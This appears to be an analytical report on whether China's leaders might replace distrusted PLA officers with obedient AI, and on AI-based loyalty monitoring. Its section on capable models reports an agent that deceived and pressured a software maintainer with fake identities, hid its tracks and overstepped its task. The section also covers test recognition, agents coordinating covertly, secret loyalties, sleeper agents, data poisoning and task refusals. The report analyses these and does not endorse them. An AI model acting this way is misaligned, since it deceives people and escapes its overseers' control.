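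*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, extended the claim from repression to the seizure of power. Forethought notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. AI that could do all their jobs would remove that check, because its makers could build it to be "singularly loyal" to one person. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government under threat of war rushes to replace soldiers with robots. It trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority if they conflict. The robots then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

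The analysis assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 Forethought considered such technology far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. The analysis does not assume a whole army has to be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. By the same reasoning, a ruler who only wants protection from his generals might need just a few reliable machine battalions around the capital, and could leave the rest of the army as it is.

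In a democracy, a military robot that obeys the president before the law has a flawed command structure, and Forethought proposes rules to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. In China, the chairman responsibility system already gives one man the final say over the PLA. A drone built to put Xi's orders above everyone else's would come close to following the existing rules, so China lacks one of the main safeguards against a coup that Forethought relies on elsewhere. Forethought also describes a danger that applies to China as much as anywhere, which is that whoever builds the machine might secretly make it loyal to someone else while the ruler believes he controls it.

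### Two forecasts about China

Nouwens applied the argument to the PLA in October 2025. She wrote that if corruption persisted in the high ranks, above all in the services most important to the PLA's missions, the leadership "could seek" AI-enabled command and control to overcome potential disloyalty. The expulsions of September 2026 have since met her condition. But a forecast that something could happen is hard to disprove, and Nouwens counts political risk and unreliable AI among the obstacles.

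The remedy in her forecast would also only partly address the complaint. Software that plans operations or sends orders to ships would not stop a corrupt general from selling promotions or taking a cut of missile contracts. It could help against a general who delays an order or quietly changes it, because the centre could detect this or bypass him. It is unclear whether the purges reveal many generals of that sort.

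The version of the argument that has drawn most attention concerns officers' competence. In *China's AI Arsenal*, a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) describe thousands of public PLA procurement requests from the previous three years. They state that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and fear that it will be overmatched in a fast-moving conflict. They predict only that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to its weak and inexperienced officers, whereas the US military requires appropriate human judgement by well-trained people. They fear that the PLA would then misread military and diplomatic signals.

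Their article is about staff officers who make mistakes and commanders who have never seen a war. It does not discuss soldiers who refuse orders, generals who plot, or the obedience of machines. Writers who cite it as evidence that Xi wants machines because they are loyal are using it for a different argument.

Bresnick also suggested in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may hinder its use of such systems. The two claims can both be true, because a leadership can buy tools that its own habits prevent the army from using well. Together they make it less certain that the purchases will shift decisions from officers to software.

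Lim connects the purges and the interest in AI most directly. He sees both as responses to the problem of keeping control of an army whose competence Xi does not fully trust. PLA Daily rejects the idea that AI could replace commanders, so Lim concludes that the leadership would be imposing any such replacement against the army's stated view.

Lim also finds a weakness in the premise that a machine can do the officer's work. Decision-support software that draws on readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records depends on people reporting truthfully. If frightened officers inflate their reports, the software will learn from false data. The more harshly a ruler treats the officers he distrusts, the worse the software becomes at the work he wants it to take over from them. Systems that learn mostly from sensors, such as those that recognise ships or track submarines, suffer much less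 because little of their data comes from officers' reports.

The PLA recognizes part of this problem. Lim counted the term for data fabrication six times in PLA Daily in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, and articles on false or concealed reporting number 50 to 70 a year. Yet in some 57,000 articles he found none that linked the pressure of a purge to the quality of the data used to train military AI. Perhaps nobody is allowed to print that the chairman's campaign makes officers lie, or perhaps nobody in the PLA has noticed the connection. Lim thinks open sources cannot show which explanation is right.

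### What the purchases show

The *Foreign Affairs* article draws on research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also published the study of procurement requests by Probasco and colleagues. That study is good evidence that the PLA wants decision support, but the evidence for why is much thinner. The study's summary states as fact that the PLA sees these systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Its list of findings states only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in them because it lacks trust in its officers' decisions. The footnote to that sentence cites an opinion article that Bresnick published in December 2024, not a procurement document. The reasons Bresnick gave for China's investment in AI, according to CSET's *The Obstacles to China’s AI Power* (2024), a short summary of the article, could apply to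 any army: better decisions, more precise operations and better use of resources.

The sample also limits what anyone can infer, because it consists of unclassified requests and contains no major weapons systems. Probasco and colleagues set aside most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies, so this study is a weak test of whether the PLA wants to replace soldiers. They also cannot tell which projects produced anything that the PLA adopted.

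The findings on targeting fit the substitution argument poorly. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, selecting a weapon and the time to use it, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking, a few concerned damage assessment, and hardly any concerned the steps at which an officer commits force. The PLA might keep requests of that last kind secret, but the public ones would mostly give officers better information for their decisions.

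Even an army with excellent officers would make the same purchases to decide faster or to match the United States. Bresnick and colleagues point out that many of the PLA's ideas resemble American programmes. The PLA is asking for large numbers of small, cheap drones, much as the Pentagon did in its Replicator Initiative. Other requests closely resemble the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all its services in one network. Many more are for ways to detect American submarines or track satellites, where the obvious motive is to counter the American navy or American satellites. The PLA does differ from the Pentagon in wanting AI to follow foreign news, identify the political views of foreign populations and predict unrest. That difference reflects a broader idea of what military intelligence is for, and we can learn little from it about Chinese officers.

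A rough calculation shows that the purchases are weak evidence that distrust of officers drives the PLA's interest in decision support. Suppose an analyst starts out 40 percent sure that it does. If it does, requests like these would be 95 percent likely. If it does not, speed and imitation would still make them 90 percent likely. After reading thousands of such requests, the analyst should be 41 percent sure.

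A request for software that sends orders to battalions without their brigade commander's approval would be stronger evidence that the party distrusts its officers. If such a request were 30 percent likely under distrust and 5 percent likely otherwise, it would raise the analyst's confidence in distrust from 40 to 80 percent. The 5 percent estimate may be too low, because an army that trusts its brigade commanders might also want to bypass them to save time.

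The timing of the requests could provide a better test. They run from January 2023 to December 2024, and the purge began with the Rocket Force in July 2023. If distrust drives the buying, the Rocket Force's requests for decision support should have risen after that month compared with those of services the purge had not yet reached. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task because many were too vague to classify, so their published results can't be used for this test. The test would also need to allow for the months or years between a decision to buy something and a public request for it.

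Some of the requests do seem to reflect distrust of people. The PLA asked for tools to monitor mobile phones and for "scoring of and early warning about personnel", based on the risky websites where they had registered. It is unclear whether these were the PLA's own personnel. If they were, the request suggests that a ruler who distrusts people may watch them more closely while keeping them in their jobs.

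In *PLA Watch #17*, Saunders considers four models for tighter control of the PLA and doubts that any would solve "what may be an unsolvable problem". He thinks the likeliest approach combines younger generals, who might be more honest and compliant, with stronger political work and better monitoring. This affects the premise that the ruler values the machine's benefits above its risks, because Xi would be comparing the machine with Zhang Youxia's more closely monitored successor, not with Zhang himself.

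## Whether obedient machines would solve the ruler's control problem

Xi can watch the next general more closely than he watched Zhang Youxia, but he cannot stop him from having ambitions. The hope that machines, which have no ambitions, would solve this problem lies behind Feldstein's claim in *Artificial intelligence and digital repression* that AI "helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems" for autocrats. Feldstein was thinking more of surveillance and censorship than of armies. In an army, the claim depends on who controls the machines, because they will obey that person even if it is not the ruler.

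### The people behind the machine

In a hypothetical case, the PLA replaces the commander of a missile brigade with software that takes orders straight from Beijing. The software checks that a message carries the right code and then follows its programming, but it cannot verify that Xi gave the order. If Xi died, whoever got the code first would command the missiles until someone changed it. A human commander would probably have called a colleague to find out what was happening.

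The commander's power over the missiles now belongs to several people whom the ruler knows less well. Like the commander, each knows things the ruler does not and can act without his noticing.

| Who gains power | Hidden information | Hidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | What the model does in situations nobody tested | Building in obedience to somebody else |
| Data suppliers | Which records are false or mislabelled | Selling careless or doctored data |
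| Maintainers and contractors | What the last update really changed | Installing another version, or leaving a fault unreported |
| Holders of access keys | Who actually sent an order | Giving orders in the ruler's name |
| Staff who set limits | Why they chose a particular number | Widening the list of targets |

Designers can do the most damage because every copy of a system inherits what they build into it. Forethought notes that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, which could pass a secret loyalty on to the next generation they help to build. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought expects armies to test their systems carefully but thinks the testers could easily miss a secret loyalty, especially if the laboratory understands the technology much better than its inspectors do. Party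 discipline inspectors would have that disadvantage in almost any AI laboratory.

A data supplier can sabotage a model without having access to it. In a poisoning attack, someone adds material to the training data that makes the finished model misbehave. In October 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that its joint work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Careless suppliers are probably more common than treacherous ones, though. A company paid by the thousand images may label trawlers as frigates because its staff are in a hurry.

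A buyer may not notice a contractor's mistakes for some time. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests that a single outside partner had built. The testers told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and the review found none as serious. Nobody could search a general's conversations this way, so machines make some hidden actions easier to find, as long as the people who keep the records are honest.

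Chinese officials have already misused a central system they had access to. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) discusses the Health Code, which during the pandemic gave people a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel. In 2022, after a corruption scandal, depositors rushed to withdraw money from rural banks in Henan province. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to protest. The software obeyed its operators, but they were using a public health system to protect themselves from a banking scandal.

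A ruler might still prefer engineers to generals, because engineers command no troops and a log of code changes is better evidence than a rumour about a private conversation between generals. But an engineer plotting against the ruler needs fewer accomplices. In Quinlivan's account, a well-trained plotter is discouraged because he must recruit many units, any of which may give him away. An engineer who can alter the model that forty brigades use may need only two or three colleagues, so informers are less likely to hear of the plot. How much she could do depends on what the machines are for. If they only sink ships, she could sabotage a war but not occupy a ministry.

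The Party could vet the engineers, open dossiers on them and put a commissar in the laboratory. That might work, but it would extend the present control system to a new group of people, and the commissar would have to understand the engineers' work.

### A hundred brigades and one model

In an illustrative case, a ruler has 100 brigades, and each has a 2 percent chance of failing to obey when he needs it. If the failures are independent, rather than linked by the brigades' dependence on the same few people, he will lose two brigades on average. He will probably lose at least one, but the chance of losing ten or more is only about 1 in 29,000.

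Suppose that all 100 brigades run the same model, and that there is a 2 percent chance that somebody has compromised it. The average loss is still two brigades, but there is a 98 percent chance that every brigade obeys and a 2 percent chance that none does. The ruler could also buy five models from unrelated suppliers and assign 20 brigades to each.

| Arrangement | Average loss | Chance of losing any | Chance of losing ten or more | Chance of losing all |
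|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent commanders | 2 | 87% | 1 in 29,000 | Practically none |
| One model | 2 | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Five independent models | 2 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 300 million |

A single model usually serves the ruler better, because he will hardly ever face the embarrassment of a brigade that refuses orders. However, if he could survive losing nine brigades but not ten, disaster is almost 600 times more likely with one model than with a hundred unreliable commanders. The model's failure need not involve treason, since a faulty update could ground every drone at once.

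Assuming that officers refuse orders independently makes them look safer than they are, because people hear of one another's refusals. The prosecutor of Xu Qinxian worried about this in 1989. If there were a 3 percent chance of a mutiny spreading through the whole army, the single model would be safer. Nobody has measured the chance of a spreading mutiny or of an unnoticed compromise of the model. But China's generals have never attempted a coup to bring down the regime, so the model would have to be very secure to be safer than they are.

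### Software that learns from frightened officers

A model that nobody has tampered with will still fail the ruler if its information is false. Lim ran several searches and found that PLA Daily never connects the purges with the data that military AI needs. He paired terms for false reporting with terms for AI, training data, poisoned data and pressure on those who report. The articles he found were about fraud in civilian statistics, enemies who tamper with data, or technical flaws in datasets.

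The leadership plainly knows that units lie, because the CMC cautioned them against faking training results in its disciplinary rules of late 2025. Lim points out that neither the rules nor the newspaper mentions that a fabricated exercise result can become training data. He argues that if an army cannot name a problem in its press, it cannot debate the problem or write doctrine about it there. This may overstate the harm, because an engineer can throw out suspicious reports without explaining in print why officers write them, and the PLA has classified channels.

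Discarding the right reports is harder. Suppose that the PLA's planning software needs 100 tanks for an attack and can choose among four battalions with 40 tanks each. Three report that 36 of their tanks are working, and the fourth reports 24. The software sends the first three, expecting 108 tanks, but every battalion has only 24 working tanks, so 72 arrive. If all four commanders had exaggerated by the same amount, engineers could have corrected for it. Instead, the software chose the units whose commanders lied, and the honest commander looks like the worst of the four, which gives him a reason to exaggerate next time.

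Software that learns from sensors avoids much of this problem, as Lim notes. The PLA could fit the tanks with devices that record engine hours and faults instead of asking the commanders. But people still label the sensor data and report how well the finished system did in its trials. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that lower officials produce the numbers that make them look competent, and that companies selling surveillance technology may overstate its reliability. Their subject is policing, but a contractor selling a submarine tracker has the same incentive. The ruler might then have sound data about submarines but only the contractor's word that the tracker works.

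Research on censorship has measured how repression spoils the data that AI learns from. Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment stop writing what they think, so an AI trained on their posts gets worse at recognising opposition. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reproduces the abstract of an earlier version, in which Yang called the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Using an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China, Yang found that the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression before. Its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people reveal what they really want, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

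Yang did find that the existence of the free world helps the censors. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how governments could train their systems on posts from platforms such as X or Facebook, where people write more freely. The PLA could study American commanders in a similar way. It can't correct its own readiness reports this way, because no foreign platform has accurate records of how many tanks run in a Chinese brigade.

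Citizens and officers are only partly comparable, because an inspector can count an officer's tanks but a censor cannot observe what citizens think. If Yang's finding about crises also applies to the military, however, the software would perform worst when fighting starts, because combat would expose exaggerated reports.

### Capable models that go beyond their orders

Even with honest engineers and accurate data, a capable model may not do what its controller wants. The best-documented case comes from a British test in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, the agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. According to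 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs with its own model, Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved a model from OpenAI.

In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

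The agent had no instructions for or against deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible within its intended scope, but the agent also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed. This finding is awkward for a ruler because the agent was trying to finish its assigned job. It used means that its principal had not imagined and would have forbidden, and then covered them up. Under the substitution argument, an officer's hidden actions come from his ambitions, but this agent hid its actions without having a career to advance.

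The model may have thought that none of it was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other developers' models. An army that runs the same software in exercises and in war would need it to be much better at telling them apart.

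Similar behaviour has occurred outside tests. According to Anthropic, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code written by an autonomous agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic simulated such failures with American models and with models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

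*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about sabotage. It found no confirmed cases among four frontier models, but some of the models frequently refused the tasks they were given. The ruler was replacing his officers to avoid such refusals, although a military laboratory could presumably train much of this behavior away.

This evidence concerns general-purpose models that work through long tasks by themselves. It has little bearing on machines that replace a gunner, since a drone that compares silhouettes with a list of warships cannot invent a false identity. It matters for software that would replace a staff officer or a commander, because such software has to decide for itself how to reach a goal, and because the ruler distrusts commanders most.

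### The adviser nobody can overrule

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns in the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that AI could take control of the ruler himself. He notes that powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while none fell to a democratic revolution. A dictator who brings in an AI more capable than himself adds a powerful subordinate he has no chance of controlling. If one person holds all the power, "whoever controls that person controls the empire". Harari thinks autocrats are easy to manipulate because they tend to be paranoid. To get a general removed, an AI would only have to make the ruler suspect him.

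Harari also acknowledges that AI might make central rule work better than before, because twentieth-century dictatorships collected more information than the people at the centre could process, and AI improves with more data. But he argues that AI makes mistakes too, and a dictatorship lacks the courts, elections and free press that would correct them. The legal theorist Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, likewise holds that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of AI.

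These broad arguments have little evidence behind them. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) places Harari's case, and its own authors' earlier one, among the "sweeping arguments", and credits Yang with testing specific hypotheses against data. The PLA's worry about models that flatter commanders is a milder and better-supported version of Harari's. If such a model misled the chairman, even without any plan to capture him, nobody could overrule him.

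### Partial replacement, repeated tests and rival systems

Machines could still help the ruler even if they solved only part of the problem. In *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts suggested to Truex that AI might reduce the principal-agent problem in surveillance. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects AI to make the Party less reliant on human police officers, though he thinks the unpredictability of China's people will remain its weak point. If software lets a ruler keep order with 10,000 men he trusts instead of 100,000 he doubts, he can choose them more carefully and pay them better.

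The ruler would still need men to enforce his orders. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that the henchmen who act on what it finds can shirk, defect or disobey. In the PLA, software might report within a minute that a brigade has not left its barracks, but somebody would still have to go and arrest the commander. Another article in the same issue of the Journal of Democracy (2026) predicts that autocrats with AI surveillance will root out bureaucrats who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies build legal protection for them. The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because removing one stubborn official takes a few loyal policemen, while clearing a square takes thousands of people, and AI has not yet reduced that number by much.

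Engineers could also test for obedience by rerunning a simulated crisis as often as they like and keeping the version that always obeys. This works less well if the model can recognise a test. Claude models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when researchers tried them on the July scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised the test. In the second case, a ruler who kept the version that always passed would be selecting for the ability to spot tests. By contrast, UK AISI found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

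The ruler could also let rival systems check one another, much as Asad and Saddam used rival armies. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose a missile battery fires only when at least two of three models accept the order as genuine, and each model has an independent 2 percent chance of being compromised. An unauthorised launch or the blocking of a genuine order would then require two compromised models, which happens about once in 850 times. With a single model, the chance would be one in 50, so the vote cuts the risk of either failure by a factor of about 17.

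The improvement depends on the models being independent. Three suppliers may hire from the same universities, buy labelled images from the same company or start from the same published model, so one flaw could appear in all three models. Separate agents also may not stay separate. In the British test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Nobody had asked those agents to check one another, so cooperating broke no rule. A ruler who did ask would have to keep the agents from communicating and trust whoever maintained the program that counts their votes.

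## AI for ideological education and loyalty monitoring

A person would have to maintain the program that counts the models' votes, and the Party usually responds to people it does not trust with political work. The PLA now wants AI to help with that too, which its writers call "smart political work" or the intelligentization of political work. If AI let Xi see which officers were loyal, he would have less reason to replace officers with machines.

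The project covers lessons tailored to each soldier, chatbots for political instructors, analysis of soldiers' online behaviour and mood, psychological screening, and data tools for vetting and discipline. The PLA seems to have made the most progress on the least ambitious of these.

### Lessons and chatbots

The PLA moved political work online long before anyone proposed using AI for it. It opened a political work network on its intranet in 2005 and began to extend it in 2012, according to Fan (2017), a Taiwanese lieutenant colonel. By 2017, brigades and regiments had propaganda vehicles with computers so that troops training in the field could log on. Fan attributes this effort to a worry that young soldiers had been using the internet for longer than they had been in the army. Xi told the Gutian conference in 2014 that political work that could not pass the test of the internet could not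 pass the test of the times. By 2019, the army's intranet carried online study, political education and Party building, according to *PLA's Political Works under the New Internet Media* (Chang and Fan, 2019).

Unlike generic lessons delivered over a network, tailored lessons require data about each soldier, in formats that different units' systems can exchange. Gao and Zhou (2023), in *A Brief Discussion on the Standards Construction for Military Political Work Informatization*, treat technical standards as the groundwork for intelligentized political work. Both work at the National Defense University's School of Political Science, so political officers were apparently still discussing this groundwork in 2023.

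In June 2026 the National University of Defense Technology issued a call for papers on political work. Its topics included datasets, platforms, risk control, and the use of large models, "digital humans" and AI agents. One topic was what "smart" means in "smart political work", which suggests that the concept is not yet well defined. Another was the "value alignment" of political-work models, which presumably means making their answers fit the Party's values. The Party would have to check this before using the models to teach soldiers. The university also wanted papers on political work in unmanned operations and on how Party committees should lead in intelligentized war, so the commissar's job in a drone unit is still open to debate.

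The PLA could copy civilian universities' plans for AI in political education. Liu and Shen (2025) write in China Youth Daily that universities are designing AI agents to assist their counsellors, the staff who look after students' political education and welfare. The agents would answer questions at any hour and take over routine work, leaving counsellors more time for individual guidance. 张国启 and 段港回 (2026), of a university school of Marxism, recommend adding specialised political material to a general model, because this takes less computing power. The political instructor of a PLA company has much the same job as a counsellor, and such a model could draft his lectures.

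The army already has suitable models. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a newspaper report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles. That autumn, Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from the previous six months and found some pilots under way. A chatbot for political instructors would therefore be easy to build, but none of this shows that any military company has one. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have proposed using AI to teach military theory (Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Focus, Methods, and Implementation Approaches of AI Empowering Innovation*), but in university courses, not in the political education of troops.

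### Phones, moods and files

The clearest requests may concern soldiers' phones. Probasco and colleagues found a request for an AI tool to screen the online footprints of thousands of people by scanning their posts on WeChat, Weibo and the video app Douyin in real time. The tool would also use phone numbers and registration records to find those who gambled, played online games or used VPNs, which get round China's internet controls. Another request sought software to recover data from deleted apps, search WeChat and Alipay payments for signs of gambling, and recognise "illegal" images. The researchers suspect that the PLA wants to guard against threats from its own ranks, but the targets could also be civilians, and the requests do not show that the tools were built or used.

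Both tools would look for conduct that leaves a record, such as a payment or a login. That could help a discipline inspector find officers with gambling debts, who are easy to bribe. Inferring a soldier's mood from his posts is harder. Yang's finding that repression degrades the data used by censorship software probably applies to barracks as well, since a soldier who knows that his commissar reads his posts will write cheerful ones.

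Psychological screening by AI is the least documented of these uses. Liu and Shen cite students' psychological troubles as one reason to give counsellors AI agents, and an army has good reason to look for soldiers in distress. But software that looks for distress would need much the same data as software that looks for disloyalty, so a depressed lieutenant might hide his illness for fear that his superiors would take it for discontent.

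Modest vetting tools are already in use. According to China Military Online (2021), a "big data" platform for conscription in Guizhou province records every medical result, every later change and the doctor responsible. It also holds files on the qualifications, experience and performance of more than 20,000 recruitment staff, including the police who carry out political vetting. This monitoring makes it harder for staff to sell a pass, but the article does not describe the platform as predicting anyone's loyalty.

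The local military command in Changde, Hunan province, added a section to a "smart Party-building" platform that already reached every village. Huang Jiancheng (2020) reported that a villager learned from the platform that his son had passed the political check for recruits, which people, not the platform, had carried out. Another parent said that he would previously have had to travel to the district's military office to find out.

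The Party still relies mainly on meetings to educate and monitor senior officers. An official article from April 2026, carried by a newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics of China, describes political training for the Party committees of units at corps level and above, and repeat reviews of the committees' "thought clean-up".

### The loyalty kiosk in Hefei

The boldest public claim came from outside the army, when the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center in Anhui province posted a video about a kiosk called the "Smart Political Education Bar" around the Party's anniversary on 1 July 2022. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party* reports that a researcher sat at a screen and took a test, then received a score and an analysis. The software combined facial expressions, brain waves and skin conductivity, which changes with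 sweating. The institute presented it as a way to measure how well people concentrated on political education and mastered it, how grateful they felt to the Party and how closely they followed its lead.

Tibetan Review's *Chinese researchers claim AI competence to gauge cadres party loyalty* reports that forty-three Party members on the research team took Party lessons while the software monitored them. The post disappeared after a public outcry in which commenters called the idea high-tech brainwashing and compared it to Orwell's Big Brother. The institute did not answer questions from Voice of America (Joyce Huang, *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'*, 2022). The withdrawal shows that the post was embarrassing, but not whether the institute stopped the research.

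Even if the institute's account is accurate, the evidence was weak. Sensors that detect attention cannot establish loyalty, because a loyal member may be bored by a lecture and a plotter may listen closely. The subjects were also the institute's own researchers, who had strong reasons to do well, and presumably none was a known opponent of the Party. Without disloyal people for comparison, nobody could tell whether the score measured loyalty.

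The reported abilities of an earlier system, "Smart Red Cloud", also go beyond its developers' description. Huang relates a Chinese news report that the system, developed in Sichuan by 2017, could monitor Party members' reactions to political education and "calculate" their loyalty. The developers' summary, from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, lists study, publishing, communication, organising activities and data services for Party building. Data services could cover many things, but the summary does not mention loyalty scores.

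### Ninety out of 585

Even if engineers overcame these problems and built a fairly accurate test, most of the officers it flagged could be loyal. For example, the PLA might test 10,000 officers, of whom 100 are disloyal. If the test caught 90 percent of the disloyal officers and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the loyal ones, it would flag 90 disloyal officers and 495 loyal ones. Only about 15 percent of the flagged officers would be disloyal, because there are so many more loyal officers to flag by mistake.

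The engineers can change the threshold, the score at which the test flags someone. The middle row shows the test just described, and the other two rows show what might happen at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Disloyal officers flagged | Loyal officers flagged | Share of flagged who are disloyal | Disloyal officers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 99 | 38% | 40 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
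| Loose | 98 | 1,980 | 5% | 2 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold punishes innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one leaves real opponents free to organise. They argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma, because threats are rare and people adapt. It could make the dilemma less severe, though. If the test were right 99 percent of the time about both groups, it would flag 99 disloyal officers and 99 loyal ones, so half of those flagged would be disloyal.

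Even that accuracy helps less when threats are rarer. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It would wrongly flag about 10,000 people. Judging by the Party's history, generals who plan coups are about that rare, but generals who take bribes are evidently more common. If half of a group of 1,000 officers had taken bribes, the middle test would flag 450 of them and only 25 honest officers, so about 95 percent of the flags would be correct. AI should therefore help discipline inspectors much more with corruption, which also leaves bank records, than with treason.

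Investigating all 585 officers before punishing anybody would take nearly a hundred inspector-years if each case took two inspectors one month. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this bottleneck and expect rulers to swing between tight and loose settings, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the Party's abrupt retreat from its pandemic controls in December 2022, after protests. The CMC might similarly order a loose threshold after a scandal and a strict one before a large exercise, when it could not spare the commanders.

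Their argument is about citizens, and some of the differences between citizens and soldiers help the ruler. They accept that AI can reliably identify known people in controlled places, and a barracks is such a place, with every soldier's face on file. Wrongly suspected officers also cannot protest in the street. But the Party would lose commanders through its mistakes, at a time when many key posts lack permanent holders.

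The Party would have to decide what counts as disloyalty before it could train software to detect it. The obvious examples are the officers it has purged. Software trained on them might learn to flag anyone who had served alongside He Weidong, even if they had done nothing wrong. The older reliability dossiers are no safer a guide, since the Party has expelled Miao Hua, who ran the system that compiled them.

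### Officers who learn the test

Disloyal officers would also study the test. Anastasopoulos and Lian invoke Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If software counts the minutes an officer spends on Xi's speeches, he will leave them open without reading them. If it monitors for complaints, he will complain in person to someone he trusts. Plotters have the strongest reason to evade the test, so it misses the people it most needs to catch and still fails loyal officers who are careless.

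Such a system may still frighten people into behaving. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. A captain who believes the software detects everything may stop gambling, which would benefit the Party. The bluff weakens once officers see the software flag someone they know to be loyal as disloyal.

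The commissars who run the system would have reasons to distort it. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to inflate the number of threats when superiors want vigilance and to suppress alerts when superiors want calm. A commissar whose brigade produced forty warnings would have to explain why his political education had failed, so he might quietly raise the threshold for a warning, much as commanders exaggerate their units' readiness.

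### Whether monitoring reduces the need for machines

A test that wrongly flags five loyal officers for every disloyal one it finds can still be valuable to a ruler choosing commanders. In the illustrative case, 9,415 officers pass the middle test and only ten of them are disloyal, or about one in 940, compared with one in 100 before the test. Xi could fill his important posts from those who passed and leave the other 585 in dull jobs without investigating anyone. He would pass over 495 loyal officers, perhaps including some of the most independent-minded, but he would have much less reason to want a machine in a commander's place.

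Now suppose that disloyal officers learn to perform loyalty so well that the test flags only 5 percent of them, the same share as among the loyal. Of the 9,500 officers who pass, 95 are disloyal. That is one in 100, the same share as before the test, so the Party has learned nothing. If Xi realises this, his distrust is unchanged and the substitution argument is as strong as before. If he still believes the old figures, he will trust his officers about nine times more than he should, and may give a disloyal general a wider command because he passed the test.

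The first outcome could make the PLA more willing to delegate to people. If the Party had good evidence of a captain's loyalty, it might let him choose how to carry out an order, as in mission command. But monitoring loyalty would not make officers more competent, so the substitution argument would still apply to weak and inexperienced officers even if monitoring were perfect.

Monitoring can also become a way of delegating decisions to machines. If a promotion committee has no time to investigate 585 flagged officers and skips them all, the software has held back 495 loyal officers without anyone judging any of them unreliable. Under the reluctance argument, the Party should be least willing to give up judgements about reliability. Yet a busy political department could leave such judgements to software before any brigade commander let a drone choose a target, and no weapons regulation would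 prevent it.

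## The Soviet attempt to automate troop control

From the 1950s until the Soviet Union collapsed, its army worked on making command scientific and partly automatic. Soviet officers tried to turn a general's decisions in battle into calculations, much as a political department does with judgements about people when it lets software decide whom to promote. This is the closest precedent for the PLA, since the Soviet army also served a Communist Party and had political officers throughout.

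### Cybernetics and the shortage of minutes

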